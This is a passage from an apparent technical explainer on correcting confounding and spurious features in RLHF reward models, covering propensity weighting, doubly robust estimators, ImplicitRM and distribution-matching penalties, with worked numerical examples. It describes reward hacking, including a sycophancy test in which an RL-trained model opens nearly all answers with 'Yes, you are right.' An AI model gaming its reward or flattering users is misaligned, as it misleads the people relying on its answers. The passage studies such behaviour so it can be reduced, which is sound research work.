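| Dataset and model | Accuracy, DPO (%) | Accuracy, Causal DPO (%) | Win rate, DPO (%) | Win rate, Causal DPO (%) |
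|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2 | 60.2 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2 | 62.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| SHP, TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.6 | 63.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 55.5 |

All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, Causal DPO led by between 2 and 15 pairs. Higher accuracy is also weak evidence that the method removed confounding, because the test labels have the same confounder as the training labels. In the example, a model that predicts 82% fits new labels better than one that predicts the adjusted 50%. The gains may come from training on several versions of each prompt, which could make a model less sensitive to its wording.

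### Weighting by the chance of feedback

Chatbot users give free feedback through clicks, copies and upvotes, but only on some of the answers they read. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues train reward models on this feedback. They point out that people respond more often to answers they feel strongly about, so the answers with feedback aren't a representative sample of all answers.

The standard correction uses the propensity $p_i$, the probability that a user gives feedback on response $i$. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_i$ be the reward model's loss on that response. The weighted loss is

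$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{o_i}{p_i}\,\ell_i.$$

Because $o_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, the factor $o_i/p_i$ is 1 on average. The weighted loss therefore has the same average as the loss the developer would compute if every user had responded.

Suppose a chatbot gives 500 factual answers and 500 conversational replies, and users rate the factual answers much more often. (The numbers are invented.)

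| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a rating | 50% | 5% |
| Ratings | 250 | 25 |
| Positive ratings | 200 | 10 |
| Weight | 2 | 20 |

Overall, 60% of users are satisfied, but 210 of the 275 ratings, or 76%, are positive. With the weights, the positive ratings count as $2\times200+20\times10=600$ out of $2\times250+20\times25=1000$, which gives the correct 60%.

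The correction makes the estimate noisier. Three more positive ratings by chance among the conversational replies would raise the estimate by six percentage points, compared with 0.6 for three more among the factual answers. The 275 weighted ratings carry about as much information as 91 equally weighted ones. If users rated only 1% of conversational replies, there would be about five such ratings, each with a weight of 100, and a single one could move the estimate by ten points. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in recommendation, where large weights can dominate the estimate.

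Developers can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10, the estimate in the example is 67%. If users never rate conversational replies, overlap fails and weighting cannot correct the bias.

Confounding is harder to correct when the chance that users rate a reply depends on whether they liked it. Suppose satisfied users rate 10% of conversational replies and dissatisfied users rate 2%. The 200 satisfied users give 20 positive ratings and the 300 dissatisfied ones give 6 negative ratings, so 77% of the ratings are positive although only 40% of the users are satisfied. Giving every conversational reply the same weight doesn't change that percentage. Weights of 10 for positive ratings and 50 for negative ones would correct it, but the developer can't estimate those weights without knowing how many of the users who gave no rating were satisfied.

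Wang, Pan and colleagues describe such a case, where strong feelings prompt the feedback. They combine propensity weights with a correction for mistaken feedback, and report that the two corrections together produce gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks.

### Two chances to be right

Instead of weighting, a developer can train an outcome model to predict the missing ratings. A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. With $\hat g_i$ for the predicted rating and $Y_i$ for the real one, it is

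$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat g_i+\frac{o_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i)\Big].$$

The weighted ratings now serve only to correct the predictions. The table shows the formula applied to the chatbot example, where the true figure is 60%.

| Predicted satisfaction with conversational replies | Assumed chance of a rating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (wrong) | 5% (right) | 60% |
| 40% (right) | 10% (wrong) | 60% |
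| 80% (wrong) | 10% (wrong) | 70% |

The estimate is right if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, it may be no more accurate than a simpler method.

Lin and colleagues brought both ideas to the training of language models. They use single texts with a numerical rating instead of preference pairs. Their weights correct for the difference between the texts that people rated and the texts that the model would write. Let $P^R(x)$ be the probability that random assignment gives a reader text $x$, and $P^f(x)$ the probability that model $f$ writes it. Each text has the weight $w(x)=P^f(x)/P^R(x)$. Causal preference optimization trains the model to increase

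$$\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,Y_i,$$

which estimates the average rating that readers would give to the model's own texts. The doubly robust version is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\big(Y_i-\hat g(x_i)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^f}\big[\hat g(x)\big].$$

If the predictions $\hat g$ are too high by some amount on the model's texts, the second term is too high by that amount, and with correct weights the first term is too low by the same amount on average. If the predictions are correct, $Y_i-\hat g(x_i)$ averages zero for every text, so errors in the weights do not bias the estimate. A randomised dataset has known assignment probabilities, so the weights are correct and the outcome model can be trained on other data, even confounded data.

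Lin and colleagues tested this with short texts about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020. Readers had rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. The researchers trained an outcome model on the same ratings with the sign reversed, so it gave the least persuasive texts the highest scores. A language model trained only on those predictions got significantly worse, but the doubly robust version did not, because it also used the real ratings. The doubly robust version did better with this reversed outcome model than with one trained on the correct ratings, which the theory doesn't predict.

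With correct ratings, plain weighting beat the doubly robust version on the Hong Kong texts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the ratings were hard to predict, so the outcome model mainly added noise. On a hate speech dataset, where ratings are easier to predict, the doubly robust version did better, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and its agreement with people was low (0.219 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but people agreed with each other even less (0.170).

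Overlap is hard to achieve for whole texts. If readers get texts at random from a collection of 1,000, each text in the collection has a probability of 1/1000 and every other text has a probability of zero, but a language model can write texts outside the collection. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little, because they first train the model to write texts similar to those in the collection. They also estimate $P^R$ with a language model, which gives every text some probability. But these estimates may be wrong, and the guarantee for a wrong outcome model holds only if the probabilities are correct.

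The weights can also become extreme as training proceeds. If training makes each token of a 100-token text 5% more likely, the text's weight grows by a factor of $1.05^{100}$, or about 130. A few texts can then determine most of what the model learns.

### When silence can mean two things

A user who copies an answer was probably satisfied. A user who doesn't copy it may have been dissatisfied, or satisfied with no reason to copy. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, the model of this behaviour is

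$$P(\text{copy})=P(\text{satisfied})\times P(\text{acts}).$$

ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate user satisfaction and another to estimate how likely the user is to act. For each response that nobody copied, it uses both estimates to assign shares to three possibilities: the user was satisfied but passive, dissatisfied but otherwise ready to act, or dissatisfied and passive. The reward model then learns from these shares.

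They tested the method on three datasets with known ratings and simulated from them which responses users would act on. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true preferences that the reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
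| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method did so on two of the three datasets. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results of such methods to having had to adapt them by counting every response without feedback as bad. A method that corrects for one kind of missing feedback can therefore make results worse when feedback is missing in another way.

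ImplicitRM did best throughout, and the researchers prove that its loss is unbiased if the estimated shares are correct. But copies alone can't establish those shares. A copying rate of 20% fits 80% satisfaction with a 25% chance of acting, but also 25% satisfaction with an 80% chance of acting. If the two networks swapped roles, they would predict the same copies. Separating satisfaction from action requires other data, such as a survey of satisfaction. The networks separated them well enough in the simulations, but real users may behave differently.

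### Penalising differences in reward

Weighting and adjustment need a record of the people or the process behind the data. If developers know only which feature is spurious, they can instead train the reward model to ignore it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward that would stay the same if only the spurious feature changed. Checking this directly would require counterfactual pairs, so they enforce the weaker condition that rewards have the same distribution for every value of the feature.

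For length, they sort responses into bins from short to long and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L_R+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are the same.

The penalty can remove reward differences that reflect real quality. Suppose that 80% of long answers and 50% of short ones are accurate, and that a perfect reward model gives one point for accuracy and nothing for length. Its average reward is 0.8 for long answers and 0.5 for short ones. The penalty treats this gap as bias, and the model reduces it by scoring long answers lower or giving accuracy less weight.

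Wang, Zhao and colleagues also test a conditional penalty, which compares long and short responses within the preferred group and within the rejected group. If labelers always prefer the accurate answer, the perfect reward model gives every preferred response one point and every rejected response none, regardless of length, so it isn't penalized. If labelers sometimes choose an answer for its length, the two groups no longer correspond to accurate and inaccurate answers, and the perfect reward model is only partly protected from the penalty.

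In a test on sycophancy, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional one to 19.78%. The user's suggested answer in these prompts was always correct, so the phrase was true. The penalty can therefore suppress a stock phrase, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model would stop agreeing with false claims.

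In another test, a model had to classify reviews as positive or negative. All positive reviews in the training data mentioned a certain concept, such as price. The table gives the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, with a bias score in brackets. A score of zero means that mentioning the concept doesn't push the model towards either answer.

| Reviews and concept | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
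|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, price | 71.5% (18.9) | 98.4% (6.9) | 99.0% (0.5) |
| IMDB, music | 74.0% (13.5) | 88.4% (9.5) | 55.7% (2.9) |
| Amazon shoes, size | 54.1% (−4.1) | 53.3% (−1.6) | 85.9% (−2.4) |

Both penalties reduced the bias in all three rows, but neither was reliably better for accuracy. On IMDB, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy for all three concepts, in one case to nearly the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave the cause to later work. The penalty may have removed information about whether a review was positive, but the experiment can't confirm this. A low bias score alone doesn't show that a penalty worked, because a model that guesses at random also has no bias.

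Equal distributions don't guarantee that the feature doesn't affect the reward, because opposite effects of length in different tasks can cancel out. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary for an invariant reward but not sufficient.

Developers can also correct a reward when they use it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe ODIN, an earlier method that trains one output for quality and another for length, then uses only the quality output in reinforcement learning. A simpler option is to estimate how much scores rise with length and subtract that amount from each new score. This carries the same risk as the penalty, because if longer answers are more accurate, the subtraction also removes some of the reward for accuracy.

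### Dividing what the model represents

All of these corrections need someone to name the confounder or the spurious feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without a name. Their method is also called CausalRM, but it has nothing to do with feedback from users' clicks. It divides the reward model's internal representation of a response into a causal part, which should contain what determines the preference, and a non-causal part for everything else. Training has four elements:

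1. The reward depends only on the causal part and has to predict the labels.
2. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.
3. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict the labels from the non-causal part, while the encoder that produces both parts learns to make it fail.
4. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.

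Yang, Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better language models in mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. The training objective doesn't fully explain the reduced sensitivity, because a spurious feature is a problem precisely when it predicts the label. If preferred responses are usually longer, the adversary can use any length information in the non-causal part to predict the label, so training encourages the encoder to remove it from there. The decoder still needs that information, which pushes it towards the causal part, where it can affect the reward.

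Only the limit on information counteracts this. It can favour a causal part that excludes length only if length adds nothing to the prediction once accuracy is known. Otherwise, keeping length can improve the objective. The labels alone don't identify which of their predictors are spurious, so a developer has to supply that information, for example by naming the spurious feature or adding ties.
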